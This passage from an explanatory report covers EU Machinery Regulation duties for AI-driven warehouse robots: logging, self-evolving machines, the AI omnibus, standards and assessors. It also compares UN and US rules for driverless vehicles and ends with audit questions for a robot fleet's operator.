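| A log covers interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload (1.2.1) | An upload on 1 March 2027 stays in the log until 1 March 2032 | Check the deletion settings, since no log will be five years old before 2032 |
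| A self-evolving machine records data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keeps them for one year (1.2.1) | The robot keeps a record of each stop or speed reduction by such a system | Ask for the records of one shift 11 months ago |

An intervention here appears to mean accessing or altering safety-related software, with or without permission. Freeing a stuck robot would not count. The five-year log is small. With four safety software releases a year, 100 robots would produce 2,000 upload entries over that period.

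These rules would have covered the supervisor's change to the top speed, from 1.2 to 1.5 metres a second, but they might not have covered the replacement of robot 41's camera. Section 1.1.9 also applies to hardware, but only to parts that transmit signals or data relevant to connecting to, or accessing, safety-critical software. A network port clearly qualifies, but it is doubtful whether a camera that feeds only the vision-language-action model does.

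It is also unclear which machines are self-evolving, because the regulation's list of definitions does not include the term. A robot that keeps learning at work clearly qualifies. A robot whose weights engineers train centrally and freeze before release is harder to classify, because its behaviour comes from machine learning but stays the same until the next update. A group that includes AI specialists is drafting a guide to the regulation, according to draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), but the guide will not be binding.

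Even if the fleet counts as self-evolving, the one-year duty covers only software-based systems that perform a safety function. It would probably cover the speed limiter's decisions, but it would not cover the model's choice of pallet. The text doesn't mention video. A year of the decision records described earlier takes 144 GB per robot, so the manufacturer can meet the duty with little storage and still leave investigators unable to see what happened.

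A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. For every machine, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. The machine may not change its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while learning. If the 100 robots updated themselves after every shift, someone would have to show that none of the 25,000 resulting sets of weights a year could create a hazard.

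Some requirements cover how a robot stops. If the power fails, the machine must not drop anything it is holding, so a suction gripper that releases its carton as soon as it loses power would be a legal problem as well as a dangerous design.

### Who may see the logs

The five-year log and the one-year record exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine, that is, to show whether it meets the essential requirements. A competent national authority, an official body responsible for checking machines, must explain why it needs the data when it requests them.

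The worker whose forearm robot 41 nearly hit could not use these provisions to obtain the record, and neither could her union, her lawyer or the company's insurer. She could complain to the authority, which might then request it. Data-protection law may separately entitle her to data about herself, such as video in which she appears.

The restriction also creates a problem for the company, whose engineers need similar data to investigate near misses. The regulation does not prohibit a separate engineering log, but it is less clear whether engineers may use the compulsory log for their own purposes. The safest approach is to keep two logs, each with a stated purpose, a deletion date and a list of permitted users. The engineering log must also comply with data-protection and employment law.

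The authority can request more than these two logs. If it makes a reasoned request, the manufacturer must hand over all the documentation needed to demonstrate conformity. This can include source code or programming logic if the authority can't check compliance without it.

### What the AI omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Its Annex I lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by a Section A law, in addition to that law's own requirements. Almost none apply directly to products covered by a Section B law, and the EU writes corresponding duties into that law instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026.

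The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

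The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object and can extend that by another two. The Commission therefore has to adopt the acts by early June 2028, or by early April to leave room for an extension.

### Are workers less protected?

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues in Social Europe that the omnibus leaves a gap in worker protection until the delegated acts apply. Its example is a forklift with an AI system that should brake when it detects a person. A worker steps out from behind boxes, the system fails to detect him, and the driver brakes just in time. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

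The Machinery Regulation does contain some AI-specific obligations, so the ETUC goes too far in saying it has none equivalent to the AI Act's. A forklift sold after 20 January 2027 will have to keep a year of data on its safety decisions if its system is self-evolving. But the ETUC is right that these rules are much narrower than the AI Act's. They do not set standards for training data, for example, and they would not give the driver or a safety representative access to the record.

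The omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for products in Section A to 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, so moving machinery to Section B is not the main cause of the delay. The duties will apply to machinery later than to other products only if the Commission misses its deadline. That is a real risk because the omnibus contains no rule that would apply the AI Act's duties to machinery in the meantime.

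Some protection for workers may disappear. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. This duty no longer applies directly to AI safety components in machinery, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. National labour law may impose a similar duty, but workers' rights would then differ between countries.

The digital-rights group EDRi makes a broader objection in *AI Omnibus deal*, arguing that machinery law was not designed for AI systems that affect the pace of work, the allocation of tasks or the monitoring of workers. The AI Act still covers some of these uses. A system that evaluates workers' performance can be high-risk whether or not it runs on a robot, and the duties for such systems start on 2 December 2027.

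Supporters of the change want to avoid assessing the same machine twice. VDMA, the German machine makers' association, had asked for machinery to move to Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the whole machine. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company.

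That figure comes from an industry group and is an upper limit. The AI Act already allowed manufacturers to combine its risk and quality management with their existing procedures, so the typical saving may be much smaller. Still, assessing one braking system twice can be expensive without making anyone safer. The omnibus will be a reasonable simplification if the delegated acts arrive on time and keep the AI Act's requirements intact.

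Those requirements may not apply to the fleet's model even then. Under the AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment, and most machines don't. The omnibus keeps a broad definition of a safety component, which includes any component whose failure would endanger people's health and safety, so the vision-language-action model could meet it. But if the manufacturer is allowed to assess its own robot, the model is not high-risk, however dangerous its mistakes could be without the safety controller.

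### What a standard does in law

A manufacturer does not have to follow a technical standard, but following a harmonised one makes it easier to show compliance. A European standard becomes harmonised under the regulation when the EU lists it in its *Official Journal*. A machine that conforms to the standard then counts as meeting the essential requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

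The Commission's minutes report a review of around 670 existing standards for use under the new regulation. Where a standard doesn't cover new requirements, such as those for AI, the Commission will add restrictions to its listing. An assessor therefore has to read the listing as well as the standard. A robot could conform fully to a listed standard and still lack evidence on changes to its software.

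A new standard, EN 50742, is meant to cover protection against software corruption under sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. The European standards bodies aimed to publish it in October 2026 and have the EU list it before January, which left manufacturers very little time. *Simplification Priorities for the Digital Omnibus* (2025), from the machine-tool industry group CECIMO, had asked the EU to postpone the cybersecurity requirements, ideally until December 2027. In April 2026 the Commission said it foresaw no delay, and the AI omnibus did not change the start date.

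Manufacturers have to act before the missing standards are published. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base risk assessments on current technical standards and, to limit their liability, also on the state of science and technology. For high-risk AI, the omnibus lets them rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until equivalent standards for machinery exist.

ISO 10218:2025 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its installation in a particular workplace. The 2025 edition replaced one from 2011 and added requirements for robots that share a space with people, which had been in a separate document. The standard is useful for the fleet's arm, but it does not fully cover an arm on a moving base. Publication by ISO has no legal effect in the EU by itself, so the manufacturer has to check whether the *Official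 Journal* lists the European version of the 2025 edition.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI in safety functions, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It is a technical specification, which needs less international agreement than a full standard and does not give a machine the legal benefit of a harmonised standard. Manufacturers can use it to support an argument about a learned person detector if they name the part and the edition or draft they followed. Robots that have to balance will need ISO 25785-1, which was still a draft in 2026.

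Standards can also conflict with the law. France raised one such conflict with the Commission's expert group, over a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine risk assessment. It said the draft would allow alternatives where physical guards are impractical, while the regulation requires physical barriers. The group agreed the draft needed to change. The outcome matters to makers of mobile robots because these robots can't work behind a fence.

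### Who may assess the robots

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. A robot like those in the fleet, whose safety functions use no machine learning, is not on the regulation's list of higher-risk products. Its manufacturer can therefore declare that it complies without an outside check, even if no harmonised standard exists.

A notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has approved for this work, must check any machine-learning system that has self-evolving behaviour and performs a safety function. It may examine a sample of the design, approve and inspect the manufacturer's quality system, or examine each machine. When the learned system is built into a robot, the compulsory check covers only that system, so a notified body could approve a person detector without testing whether a loaded robot with worn brakes stops in time.

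When logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people are sold separately, their makers can do the assessment themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body. Until the EU lists EN 50742, the maker of the fleet's laser scanner may need one for the new software requirements.

| Assessor | Independence | Access |
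|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's own staff | Weak, because their employer wants to sell the robot | Everything the manufacturer has |
| A notified body | It may not design, sell, own or use the machines it assesses, but the manufacturer pays its fee | The documents and machines that the chosen procedure requires |
| A national authority | No financial stake in the sale | All documents needed to show conformity, after a reasoned request |
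| An assessor hired by the operator | Depends on the contract and on who can dismiss the assessor | Whatever the contract allows |

Of these four, only the hired assessor is likely to see how the company runs the fleet from week to week. The Machinery Regulation deals mainly with the machine as the manufacturer supplies it, and leaves much of workers' protection during use to national rules. An assessor who sees only what the company has prepared can judge little more than its paperwork, so the company's contract should let the assessor choose robots at random, stage test scenes without notice, interview workers without a manager present and read the records of failed tests.

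### UN rules for driverless vehicles

Safety cases are becoming compulsory for road vehicles. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted for two sets of rules on automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. The manufacturer must also present a safety case and report on safety after the vehicles enter service, with the DSSAD recorder supplying some of the data.

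In-service reporting matters because tests before approval can rule out only fairly frequent failures, as the fleet calculations showed. The assessor therefore also has to audit how the manufacturer finds faults, and then check the safety case against what happens on the road.

Regulation 185 was not yet law in late 2026. It belongs to a 1958 agreement under which one country's authority approves a type of vehicle and the other participating countries recognise the approval. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, records that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July. Countries have six months from the notification to object.

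If more than one-fifth of the participating countries object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it becomes law on the day of its adoption, which would be about 30 January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation on that date, is not bound by it then. The notice still calls the text a draft and prints the number 185 in brackets, although the June vote is sometimes mistaken for the start date.

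Global Technical Regulation 26 binds manufacturers only once a country puts it into national law. It comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, which are not part of the 1958 agreement. A country that voted for the regulation must start its own process for considering the rules, but it may decide not to adopt them.

### Crash reports in the United States

US federal law does not require driverless cars to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA, the road-safety agency, investigates problems afterwards. It relies partly on a standing order from 2021 that requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes.

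Under the amended version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a serious crash, such as one in which someone dies, goes to hospital or is struck while walking or cycling. The earlier version, which applied when Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian, allowed one day for the first report. The order covers crashes in which the automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that the system had just switched off. Less serious crashes of driverless cars go into monthly reports if they cause enough damage. NHTSA has amended the order several times, so companies need to check which version applies.

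The order covers only crashes, so a Waymo car that drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would not have triggered a report, even though the same fault could have killed a child. NHTSA began investigating the school-bus cases because of a media report.

The order also covers only public roads. If the fleet worked in a US warehouse, the company would come under the workplace safety agency, OSHA. Employers have to report a work-related death within eight hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. None of these rules would have required a report of robot 41's near miss.

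### Duties by type of system

| System and place | Before use | Records and reports | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot with conventional safety functions, EU, from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, technical documentation and CE mark | Installed safety software, changes to it and a five-year log | The manufacturer |
| Warehouse robot with a self-evolving safety function, EU, from 20 January 2027 | The same, plus limits on its task and movement space | The same, plus one year of data on safety decisions | A notified body for the self-evolving system |
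| Machine with high-risk AI, EU, by 2 August 2028 | The same, plus the requirements in the delegated acts | Logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, in a form the delegated acts will set | A notified body |
| Driverless road vehicle in a country that applies UN Regulation 185, from about 30 January 2027 | Safety management system, safety case and approval | DSSAD data and in-service reports | The national approval authority or its testing body |
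| Driverless road vehicle, US | The manufacturer's own certification and any state permit | Crash reports to NHTSA | The manufacturer, with NHTSA investigating afterwards |
| Warehouse robot, US | The employer's general duty to remove serious recognised hazards | Reports of deaths and severe injuries to OSHA | The employer, with OSHA inspecting |

### Questions for the fleet's operator

An assessor visiting the warehouse should ask questions that the company can answer only with evidence:

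1. When did each robot reach the market, and has any later change made the company its legal manufacturer? Ask for the written decision on each change.
2. What is this robot running now? Choose the robot, and compare its software, map, limits and parts with a single approval.
3. Which safety functions depend on a learned component, and can that component change after release? Ask what happens if it misses a person.
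4. What does the robot do when a worker kneels on a pallet and leans into its path? Stage the scene with a dummy, a full load and brakes near their wear limit.
5. Can the company produce the decision records for a shift 11 months ago? Choose the date without warning.
6. Which near misses did workers report that the recorders missed? Ask the workers as well as the safety manager.
7. Who can take all 100 robots out of service, and when did that person last restrict any of them? Ask whether the decision cost the company money and whether a manager tried to reverse it.
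8. Which claims in the safety case has the company narrowed or withdrawn in the past year? If there are none after several updates and near misses, find out whether anyone has been checking them.
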